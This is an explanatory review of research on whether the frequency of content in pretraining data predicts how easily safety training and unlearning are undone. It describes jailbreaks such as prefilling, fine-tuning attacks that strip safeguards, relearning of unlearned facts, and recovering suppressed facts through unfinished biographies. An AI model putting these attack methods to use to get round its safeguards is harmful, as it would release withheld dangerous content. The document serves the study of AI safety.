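# Does pretraining frequency predict how easily safety training is undone?

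## What is being predicted, and what could predict it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build such models in stages. The stage that takes the most computing power is pretraining: they run the program over billions or trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web, and adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another, until it predicts the text well. In symbols, pretraining minimises

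$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{N-1})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula separates good text from bad. If the corpus holds instructions for making poisons, or page after page of abuse, the model learns to continue those as well.

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then refine in a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls post-training. This stage includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that people want and penalising those they don't). Safety training is the part of post-training that developers use to stop harmful outputs, for instance by training the model to imitate examples of refusals.

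The question is whether the amount of harmful material in the pretraining text predicts how easily safety training is undone. If it does, a developer could inspect a corpus to predict which safeguards are likely to fail. There would also be a strong case for data filtering, which means removing chosen text before pretraining. Otherwise, measuring how much harmful text a corpus contains would be mostly wasted effort.

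### Suppressing something, and undoing the suppression

Refusal training teaches a model to decline. Unlearning has a more ambitious goal. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) says that the updated model should neither show nor retain the knowledge or behaviour in a set of examples to forget, and that its performance on unrelated tasks should stay the same. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) adds that a successfully unlearned model behaves much like one retrained from scratch without the forgotten data.

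Retraining a large model for every deletion would cost far too much, so most methods approximate it with more fine-tuning. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the usual objective as a sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

with one term for the material to remove, one for the material to keep, and a number $\alpha$ that sets the balance. The forgetting term comes in several versions. Gradient ascent is ordinary training run backwards: it lowers the probability of the target answer where pretraining raised it. Another version borrows its loss from preference training, which normally contrasts a good answer with a bad one, and supplies only the bad one. The crudest just trains the model to reply "I don't know", at which point the line between unlearning and refusal training has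 more or less disappeared.

Safety training can be undone in three ways. One is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce an output it was trained to withhold. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ranks attacks by how hard they are to defend against, starting with the plain request ("how to make a bomb"), which standard safety training handles. Prompts that a computer search has optimised to make the model comply rather than refuse are harder to stop. Prefilling is usually harder still. The attacker writes the opening of the model's own reply ("Sure, here is"), and the model continues from there.

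Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In a fine-tuning attack, someone deliberately removes the safeguards, typically by training the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, such as a company's own documents or a general set of instructions, and any damage to the safeguards is accidental.

Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after a small amount of new training. If the new training data contain the forgotten fact, the model may simply be learning it again. Yoon and colleagues therefore require that nothing in the new data states the forgotten fact when they study what they call benign relearning. A model that had never seen the fact should not produce it after such training, so if the unlearned model does, unlearning left some trace of it.

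### Knowledge and propensity

Undoing safety training can restore a model's knowledge or its propensities. Knowledge is what a model can state or do, such as listing the steps of a synthesis or naming somebody's employer. A propensity is what a model tends to do, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. A useful answer to a dangerous question requires both. A jailbroken model may comply fully and still produce nonsense because it never learned the relevant chemistry.

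In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that scientific knowledge and tendencies such as toxicity or compliance depend on pretraining data in different ways. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or compliant without knowing anything in particular. This is a hypothesis, but it affects what one could count when measuring pretraining frequency. The relevant text for a fact is the text that states it, but it is much less clear which text is relevant to compliance with harmful requests. Perhaps only transcripts of people helping with crimes should count, or perhaps every how-to page on the web should, since each gives people what they asked for.

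The word "absent" is also ambiguous, even when applied to facts. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes. In it, "drug B leads to heart failure" is harmless because patients ask about side effects, while "heart failure can be caused by drug B" is harmful because it answers somebody who wants to cause heart failure. A developer could delete every sentence of the harmful form and still leave the same fact in the corpus. Barez and colleagues similarly worry that, after unlearning, a model may rebuild the knowledge it lost by combining harmless knowledge it kept.

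### Hard to suppress is not the same as quick to return

Content is hard to suppress if much of it still comes out after safety training, and quick to return if a little further fine-tuning brings it back. Safety training could suppress some content completely and ten steps of fine-tuning could still restore it. A study of one property is easy to cite as if it were a study of the other, though the literature has separate names for them. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs, from rebound, the speed with which it returns to that distribution under later training. Barez and colleagues list robustness to relearning as a separate item in their scheme for evaluating unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues measure what is left after unlearning, which concerns suppression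 only.

Differences in how much unlearning suppresses facts can also distort measurements of how easily they return. In a hypothetical example, unlearning lowers a model's accuracy to 40% on common facts and 5% on rare facts, and ten steps of relearning then add 20 points to both. The common facts are now at 60% and the rare ones at 25%. A reader who compared only these final scores would wrongly conclude that common facts return more easily, when both returned at the same speed from different starting points. A proper measurement should start from equal suppression, or at least report the gain as well as the final score.

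### Four quantities called frequency

"Frequency" can also be measured in several ways. The simplest is to count mentions. In their controlled experiment, Krishnan and colleagues raise this count for some fictitious people by including their biographies ten times as often as others. For real facts, they use co-occurrence, the number of times two names, such as a country and its capital, appear within 200 tokens of each other. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to pretraining text, lists other proxies researchers have used, including the number of relevant documents and the number of matching word sequences. It uses mentions of the entity itself, on the grounds that matching strings gives a less accurate estimate.

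The share of tokens that some content takes up depends on how much other text there is, while a count does not. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which concerns the rules that models gain and lose during pretraining, so names absolute and relative frequency separately when it reviews earlier work on grammar. Another measure is total data volume, the size of the whole pretraining corpus. Ji and colleagues use it in their theorem on elasticity, the tendency of a trained model to move back towards its pretraining distribution when someone trains it further. Unlike the other measures, total volume does not measure how common any particular content is.

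An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a poison called velorin comes from a plant called marrowcress. One developer pretrains on 1 billion tokens and another on 1 trillion, and each corpus mentions velorin 1,000 times, in sentences of 20 tokens. The number of mentions is the same, but the share of tokens differs a thousandfold, since the 20,000 tokens about velorin make up 0.002% of the small corpus and 0.000002% of the large one. The small corpus is heavy on botany, so velorin and marrowcress appear close together 800 times. The large one mentions velorin mostly in crime novels, and the two names appear close together only 30 times. If both developers use 10 million tokens of safety training, the first has 100 times as many pretraining tokens as safety training tokens, and the second has 100,000 times as many.

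In which model should the origin of velorin be harder to suppress? If the count matters, there should be no difference. If share or co-occurrence matters, it should be harder in the model with the small corpus. If total volume matters, it should be harder in the model with the large one. All of these are versions of "frequency makes suppression harder", and they give three incompatible answers. (Repetition adds a further wrinkle. A developer who runs the small corpus through training 100 times exposes the model to 100,000 mentions, although the corpus still contains 1,000.)

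### Three accounts

The frequency account holds that content seen more often in pretraining is harder to suppress and comes back more easily. Krishnan and colleagues hypothesize that frequent facts are harder to unlearn because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. Ji and colleagues offer a version based on data volume, in which the much larger pretraining set outweighs the small alignment set.

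According to the shallow-alignment account, safety training is easy to undo because of a flaw in the training itself. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, enough to produce "I cannot" and little else. If prefilling or a little fine-tuning gets the model past those tokens, the rest of the answer is much as the base model would have written it, whatever the subject.

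On the representation account, recovery depends on how the network represents the content, meaning the pattern of internal activity that carries it, and on whether that representation survives safety training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that suppressing an unwanted behaviour does not ensure that the representations supporting it are gone. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier version of this idea from Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath.

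For knowledge, the accounts lead to these expectations:

| Account | Rare content | Common content | Absent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Easy to suppress, slow to return | Hard to suppress, quick to return | Nothing to return; an attacker must teach it from scratch |
| Shallow alignment | Safeguard fails as easily as for anything else; the answer may be poor | Safeguard fails just as easily; the answer is fuller | Safeguard still fails, but the model has no real answer to give |
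| Representation | Returns quickly if its encoding survived, however rare it was | Returns quickly only if its encoding survived | Nothing to return, unless the model can build it from related content |

The last column is the least useful for choosing between the three accounts. All of them predict that knowledge will be hard to elicit from a model that never acquired it, directly or by inference. An experiment that removes a topic from the corpus entirely may therefore have very encouraging results for safety but provide little evidence on whether frequency is the right explanation. We can distinguish the accounts by comparing rare and common content when both are present in the corpus.

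These explanations can also overlap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, uses "shallow alignment" more broadly to mean that some post-training changes visible behaviour more readily than underlying knowledge and reasoning. This is close to the representation account, though the survey warns that the evidence does not show that post-training affects only style. Frequency might also work through representations, if repeated exposure produces a more durable encoding. Frequency would then predict recovery only as a proxy for encoding, and two equally frequent facts with different encodings should differ in how easily they are recovered.

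### What else varies with frequency

Common content differs from rare content in ways other than frequency, and each of these differences could produce an apparent effect of frequency or hide a real one.

Common and rare content can differ in how varied the wording is. A fact that appears 10,000 times on the web appears in many phrasings, while a fact that appears five times may do so in five copies of one sentence. Even in the controlled experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, variety can rise with the count, because they produce the extra biographies by drawing new sentence templates for the same facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, keep the set of facts fixed and vary only whether the training text gives one description of each or several. They also vary whether a fact stands alone or shares a paragraph with facts that the model should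 keep, which is another way common and rare content may differ.

Models have also learned common content better than rare content before any unlearning begins. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a study of continued pretraining, treats frequency as a predictor of whether a model learns a fact at all. A fact the model had barely learned will look easy to remove and slow to return, and this may have little to do with the unlearning. Wu and colleagues adjust for unequal starting points by dividing each score by its value before unlearning. This helps, but it can't make the comparison reliable when scores on the rare facts were near zero to begin with.

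Safety training may also cover common content more heavily. Li and colleagues attribute the reliable refusal of direct requests to similar examples in safety datasets. People who write these datasets think of bombs before obscure toxins, so a topic that is common in pretraining will often be common in the refusal examples too. This coverage could hide a real effect of frequency by making common content look well protected, even if frequency alone makes it harder to suppress.

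Developers who pretrain on more text usually also train larger models and put more work into safety training. Comparing released models with large and small corpora therefore does not isolate the effect of total data volume.

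## What theory says about data volume and rare behaviour

Total data volume has the most developed theory of any of the quantities called frequency, in the elasticity theorem of Ji and colleagues. Rare behaviours have a separate theoretical literature, mostly about prompts.

### The model as a compressor

The theorem relies on an equivalence between prediction and compression. Anyone who can predict text can also compress it by giving short codes to likely passages and long codes to unlikely ones. A passage with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 3 bits for a probability of 1/8 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. The average code length is the pretraining loss in different units, so lowering the loss also lowers the average code length.

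Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree. They write text in 0s and 1s, so every response is a path of left and right turns from the root. They weight each branching point by the share of responses that pass through it. A finite model captures only the top layers of the tree, and a larger model captures more of them. When one model compresses several datasets together, it learns the average of their trees, weighted by dataset size.

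The theorem involves three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment (which here includes safety training) and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. If the pretraining dataset is $k$ times the size of the alignment dataset, then as the fine-tuning data grow from nothing, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less under the same pull.

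The proof assumes that the probabilities in every tree follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory, but the ratio doesn't actually need it. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average losses on the pretraining and alignment data. The best compressor for the two together minimises $kL_1 + L_2$. At a minimum, a small change leaves the total the same to first order, so

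$$k\,\Delta L_1 + \Delta L_2 \approx 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Delta L_2 \approx -k\,\Delta L_1.$$

Suppose that $k$ is 1,000, say 1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion of alignment. Fine-tuning then shifts the log probability of the average pretraining token by 0.00001 nats and that of the average alignment token by 0.01 nats. (Losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) Over 100 tokens, the probability of a piece of web text changes by 0.1%, while a refusal that loses 0.01 nats per token falls to 37% of its former probability.

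The paper omits the minus sign. Ji and colleagues measure fit by a "normalized compression rate", defined as a constant minus the code length. A higher rate therefore means a better fit, though they state the opposite. They claim that the rates for both datasets rise as the fine-tuning data grow, which would mean that the model fits both better. This can't be right for a model that starts at the best compromise between them. The error arises because, when calculating the change for the pretraining data, they drop a term as large as the one they keep. If the datasets are as unrelated as the proof assumes, the corrected calculation shows the fit to the alignment data improving slightly. The $k$-fold ratio still holds, but it shows only that the fit to the alignment data is sensitive to fine-tuning. Whether fine-tuning makes that fit worse depends on what the fine-tuning data contain.

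The theorem also treats the model as if it learned from all the data at once. Suppose refusals make up 90% of replies to a harmful request in the alignment data and 1% in the pretraining data. With $k$ at 1,000, the combined tree gives refusal a probability of (1,000 × 0.01 + 0.9)/1,001, or about 1.1%, so the model would hardly ever refuse. In practice, developers do safety training last, and it changes the model much more than its share of the tokens would suggest. A working safety-trained model is therefore not at the weighted average the theorem describes.

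### Tests of elasticity

The experiments therefore matter more. Ji and colleagues tested resistance in three open models from Meta: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (weights) and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on general instructions, truthful answers or safe replies, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones ("forward" alignment) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones ("inverse" alignment). The inverse direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes wide, such as 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 on general instructions, and sometimes negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the smaller Llama 2 on truthful answers. However, the two directions use different target texts. If earlier copies write more predictable answers, those answers would be easier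 to learn for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one version these were favourable and unfavourable film reviews from IMDb, and in the other, safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled conversations. Models with more positive training started out better, declined faster on the first negative examples and ended up worse. Starting higher gave them further to fall, but that alone wouldn't put them below the others at the end. The same thing happened with film reviews when the negative examples came first, so rebound isn't limited to harmful content.

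Neither test varies the amount of pretraining, so the team also used TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released copies from several points in its pretraining. The team compared copies at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and in an appendix at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. With more pretraining, negative examples caused a faster initial fall. This is the most direct evidence for the data-volume version of the frequency account.

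The theorem has a single $k$ for each model, though, so bombs and obscure toxins get the same value. One could try to define $k$ for each topic instead, as the ratio of pretraining text to safety examples on that topic. A million tokens about bombs and 10,000 tokens of refusals would give a $k$ of 100, and so would 1,000 tokens about a toxin and 10 tokens of refusals, so a common topic need not be more fragile than a rare one. Ji and colleagues neither prove nor test this version.

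### Over-training

The TinyLlama result may also reflect a more general effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, taken from different points in its pretraining. After instruction training, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before instruction training.

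To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model was trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning with steps of a fixed size had the same effect.

The pretraining knowledge itself became fragile here. Under the elasticity theorem it should have become firmer, because a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring. If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, safety training would wear off faster in the later copies of TinyLlama even without any special pull towards the pretraining data. This explanation is limited because Springer and colleagues did not measure safety, and they found no over-training in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens.

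Copies from a single training run also differ in learning rate, as Springer and colleagues point out. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute over-training to this decay "rather than token budget alone". Part of their evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was steady, regardless of the number of tokens, and rose sharply once the rate fell. Forgetting under fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

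Rofin and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. The number of tokens probably has some effect of its own, since the small models in the noise experiment became more sensitive with more tokens even though they all finished with a learning rate of zero. But the TinyLlama comparison can't separate data volume from general sensitivity or the learning rate. A better test would be to pretrain separate models on different amounts of text, finish them all in the same way, and then fine-tune them. Elasticity predicts that with more pretraining, fine-tuning will change safety training more easily and pretraining knowledge less easily. General sensitivity predicts that it will change both more easily.

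### Rebound without data volume

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound from a formula in which the size of the pretraining corpus does not appear. They track the probability $\pi^+$ that a model's reply is aligned, with $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$, and split its change under fine-tuning into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's present state. In the simplest case, which ignores how learning one token affects others, the rebound force is

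$$-\,\pi^+ \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 \;+\; \pi^- \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^-)^2,$$

where $\tilde\pi_i^+$ is the probability of token $i$ coming next, given that the reply will be aligned, and $\tilde\pi_i^-$ is the same for replies that won't be. Each sum measures how narrow the model's replies are. If aligned replies always begin with the same word, the first sum at that position is 1. If they begin with any of ten words equally often, it is 0.1.

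Suppose a model gives aligned replies 90% of the time, and its other replies are spread over ten opening words. If safety training taught one fixed refusal, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If it taught ten varied openings, the force is −0.08. With the same pretraining, the narrower safety training produces a pull away from alignment about eleven times as strong.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safe replies with four levels of variety. The models started with equal safety rates, but those trained on less varied replies lost their safety faster, whether the later data were harmful answers or ordinary instructions. In another experiment, the team trained models towards some behaviour, reversed the training until they scored like the base model, and then repeated the original training. Models with a longer first round learned faster the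 second time. Elasticity, the pull towards the pretraining distribution, doesn't explain this, because all the models had returned to the same score. Huang and colleagues present their account as a complement to elasticity. They can't measure the two forces directly in a large model, and pretraining volume could still matter indirectly by shaping the model's replies.

Other recent work is similarly divided. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a theory in which data volume plays no role. In this theory, fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, first moves the model in a direction that doesn't affect safety, then curves towards weights that do. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts elasticity and extends it to single training examples. It argues that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would have predicted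 do most to return the model to its pretrained behaviour.

### Why rarity enters only as a logarithm

A jailbreak prompt leaves the weights alone, so a different theory applies. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .$$

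The number $\alpha$ is the prior, the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. A prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule, which in logarithms is an addition:

$$\log \frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

The last term is the evidence in the prompt, or how much more likely the bad component was than the other to produce that text. For the two components to be equally probable given the prompt, this evidence must cancel the prior. That takes $\log 99$, or about 4.6 nats, if $\alpha$ is 1%, and $\log 9{,}999$, or about 9.2 nats, if $\alpha$ is 0.01%. If the behaviour is 100 times rarer, the attacker's prompt must therefore supply about 4.6 more nats of evidence.

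How much text is that? Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from the bad component supplies at least $\beta$ nats of evidence on average. They then prove that some prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad component, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining difference. For two behaviours in Llama models, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimate $\beta$ at 5 to 20 nats and $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30. Even the larger of these priors is about one in 66 million. Yet the extra 4.6 nats amount to less than one sentence. When they fed Llama 2 13B's chat version text from a copy that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable, it turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences.

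Rarity therefore has a small effect in this theory, and $\beta$ can easily outweigh it. Halving $\alpha$ adds 0.7 nats to $\log(1/\alpha)$, whereas halving $\beta$ doubles the length of the prompt. Wolf and colleagues found $\beta$ to be about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in its base model, and they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. Suppose that safety training cuts $\alpha$ from 1% to one in 100 million and raises $\beta$ from 4 to 20. Leaving out the $\epsilon$ terms, the prompt length goes from 4.6/4 ≈ 1.15 sentences to 18.4/20 = 0.92, so the safety-trained model needs a slightly shorter prompt.

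The prior is also the probability of a behaviour before any prompt, which differs from the frequency of a topic. The invented poison velorin may be extremely rare in a corpus, but a user who types its name has already supplied most of the evidence that the conversation is about velorin. The remaining obstacle is the model's tendency to refuse rather than answer once the topic is known, and we can infer little about that tendency from how often the corpus mentions velorin.

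### Where the argument could fail

The logarithmic relationship depends on each new sentence supplying as much evidence as the first. If sentence $n$ supplied only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much, the total would grow as $\sqrt{n}$, and going from 4.6 to 9.2 nats would take four times as many sentences instead of twice as many. Wolf and colleagues show that prompts that elicit the behaviour still exist under this kind of decline. If the evidence declined faster, as $1/n$, a behaviour 100 times rarer could need a prompt 100 times longer. In their measurements on Llama 2, the evidence stayed at about 20 nats per sentence over the lengths they tried, which favours the logarithmic relationship for short prompts.

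A more basic problem is that a language model gives every string a non-zero probability, including a correct recipe that it never learned. If the model were guessing blindly among 32,000 tokens, a particular 500-token recipe would have a log probability of about −5,200 nats. If each sentence the attacker wrote raised that by 20 nats, the attacker would need about 260 sentences, and anyone who could write them would in effect already have the recipe. The theorem is alarming only when the model contains a component that has learned the behaviour, which is more plausible for insults than for unfamiliar chemistry.

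Wolf and colleagues also prove that a prompt exists, without showing that an attacker could find it. They generated their own prompts with a model they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The theorem covers a model with fixed weights and no external safeguards, so a developer who screens prompts or cuts off long ones may still block the attack.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tests the Bayesian account by using fine-tuning to suppress an ability in models trained on artificial data, then trying to restore it by putting many examples of it in the prompt. A formula with an explicit prior for each task accurately predicted when the suppressed behaviour returned, both in these models and in released ones. This supports treating suppression as a lower prior that enough evidence can overcome, but it doesn't show how closely the prior after safety training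 follows the behaviour's original frequency in pretraining.

### Learning rare content, and keeping it suppressed

Frequency matters more for whether a model learns something in the first place. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) proves that a model's average error on prompts about harmful subjects is at most its overall error bound divided by $\alpha$, the share of such prompts in the pretraining data. If the overall bound is 0.001 and harmful subjects make up 1% of prompts, the error on them is at most 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. If they make up 0.01%, the bound is 10, which is no guarantee. The model may still learn the rare material well, but good average performance no longer ensures it. A hundredfold drop in frequency could therefore determine whether a model ever learns a recipe, while adding less than a sentence to the prompt needed to extract it.

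Su and colleagues then present a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". In it, the chance of a successful jailbreak depends on how many different harmful answers the model could give, compared with safe ones, and on how far an attacker can shift the output by rewording the request. The share $\alpha$ plays no part. Ten thousand copies of one recipe would count as a single answer, so repetition does not change the count.

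The paper's title overstates its result. The theorem assumes that the model can still produce harmful answers after safety training and that rewording a prompt can shift the output by a set distance. Its guarantee also weakens as safety training concentrates the model's outputs on very safe answers, and it disappears once they are concentrated enough.

The assumption that harmful answers stay within range has a good basis in a common form of safety training. It rewards good replies and penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, with a number $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward. No reply reaches zero. In logarithms,

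$$\log\frac{p(\text{harmful})}{p(\text{safe})} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})} - \frac{r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{harmful}}}{\lambda} .$$

If one harmful reply has 100 times the odds of another in the reference model, that difference of 4.6 nats survives training as long as the reward gap is the same for both. This gives the frequency account a precise mechanism, but other factors could easily outweigh it. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 lowers a reply's log-odds by 10 nats, and a gap of 1.5 lowers them by 15. Modest differences in how thoroughly developers train against two topics could therefore reverse the order that pretraining gave them. Su and colleagues changed the reference for harmful prompts to a model that had received a safety reminder, which made jailbreaks less successful on average without any change to the pretraining data.

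## Unlearning facts of known frequency, and how they return

If safety training works as that last formula describes, answers that were common in pretraining should stay easier to elicit unless developers train harder against them. Testing this on facts requires knowing how often the model saw each one. Krishnan and colleagues set the counts themselves by training small models on invented biographies, and looked them up for a released model whose pretraining corpus is public.

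### Invented biographies

The invented world has 10,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, worded using a template from a pool of 50. There are also 60,000 questions with answers, such as which company a person worked for. The team trained four models on this material, with 20 million to 210 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

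Every model saw biographies of all 10,000 people but questions about only half of them. The other half formed three groups of nearly equal size. Biographies of the high-count group appeared ten times as often as those of the low-count group, and the third group served to measure collateral damage. By the end of training, the models completed biographies with about 99% accuracy and answered questions about all three groups with about 80% accuracy. They reached that level sooner for the high-count group. But both groups had about the same score when unlearning began, so the rare facts are unlikely to have looked easy to remove just because the models had barely learned them.

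The team then unlearned one attribute at a time, using only the questions. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives the correct answer $y$ to question $x$. They compared three versions of the forgetting loss:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}} &= \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} &= \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\\
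\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} &= -\log \pi_\theta(\text{“I don't know”} \mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\beta$ is a setting that was 0.1 in the small models. Gradient ascent pushes down the log probability of the correct answer equally hard however improbable the answer has become. SimNPO, the version adapted from preference training, pushes less as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the push falls to about half when the answer averages −10 nats per token, and to about 1% at −50.

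In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on the employer attribute took question-answering accuracy below 20% for both groups, at a similar pace, but biography completion ended about 20 points higher for the high-count group. The same pattern appeared for other attributes, for larger models and for SimNPO. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while losing the answers to the questions.

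Frequency made little difference to how quickly the models stopped answering direct questions, but it affected how much could still be recovered through unfinished biographies. Unlearning had left the biography format untouched, and the high-count group had ten times as much text in that format. A developer who checked only direct questions would have concluded that the models had forgotten both groups equally well, even though an attacker using unfinished biographies would have recovered more about people in the high-count group.

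### Real facts in a public corpus

The second experiment used OLMo-7B, an open model pretrained on a public corpus called Dolma. Krishnan and colleagues collected questions about capitals, book authors, and assorted facts from Wikipedia (the last from a benchmark called ZSRE), and used co-occurrence counts to split each set into rare, medium and common facts.

| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group | Ratio |
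|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

They had the model unlearn either the rare or the common facts, and used the medium-frequency facts as the set it should retain. One test rephrased the questions. The other showed the model a question with its answer and measured the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

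The common facts were again harder to unlearn. For the same drop in general ability, accuracy on the rephrased questions fell less for common facts, or it fell as far but the true-or-false score stayed above 99% of its starting value. For capitals and Wikipedia facts, the team reports the effect on both tests under all three loss functions. The evidence is less consistent for book authors, which have the smallest ratio. The team claims the effect for every experiment in the main text, but in the plot captions it reports the effect on only one of the two tests under gradient ascent and refusal training, and on neither under SimNPO.

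"Rare" and "common" are relative to the kind of fact. Aruba and Oranjestad appear together 44,341 times, which is rare among capitals but would be common among books. The experiment therefore supports the claim that, within one kind of fact, more frequent facts are harder to unlearn, but it doesn't give a count above which unlearning starts to fail.

The counts also have errors. "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice" and Shakespeare appear together only 128 times, presumably because few people write out the full title. Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello* must appear in the training data far more often than that. Errors like this make the frequency groups less distinct, which would make a real effect look smaller. The effect could also look larger than it is, because several of the most common Wikipedia facts are about which continent a country is in, and a model that had forgotten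 the answer for Libya could still guess Africa.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Refusal training was the exception in the small models, leaving biography completion above 98% for both groups. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorised "I don't know" as a reply to the questions, because the phrase never appeared in the invented pretraining data.

Another reason is that the correct answer $y$ appears in the first two losses but not in the third, the refusal loss. The refusal loss would have the same form if a person in the invented world had worked for a different company. The refusal training teaches the model a new reply to a question, and nothing in it specifically weakens the link between the person and the employer.

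A larger audit, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It examined 398 released models that researchers had fine-tuned on facts about invented authors and then trained to unlearn some of those facts. On prompts where a model no longer produced words connected with a forgotten author, the team looked for those words in its middle layers. A score of 0 matches a model that never saw the author, and 1 matches the model before unlearning. Models trained only to say they don't know had a median score of 1.00. The median was 0.59 for models trained with a preference method, which favours "I don't know" over the true answer and so includes that answer in its loss.

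This result is close to what the shallow-alignment account predicts. If refusal training blocks one route to a fact but leaves the fact in place, an attacker who finds another route should reach common and rare facts about equally well, provided the model learned both. But both groups were above 98% in the small models, which left almost no room for an effect of frequency to appear, so the result can't rule one out.

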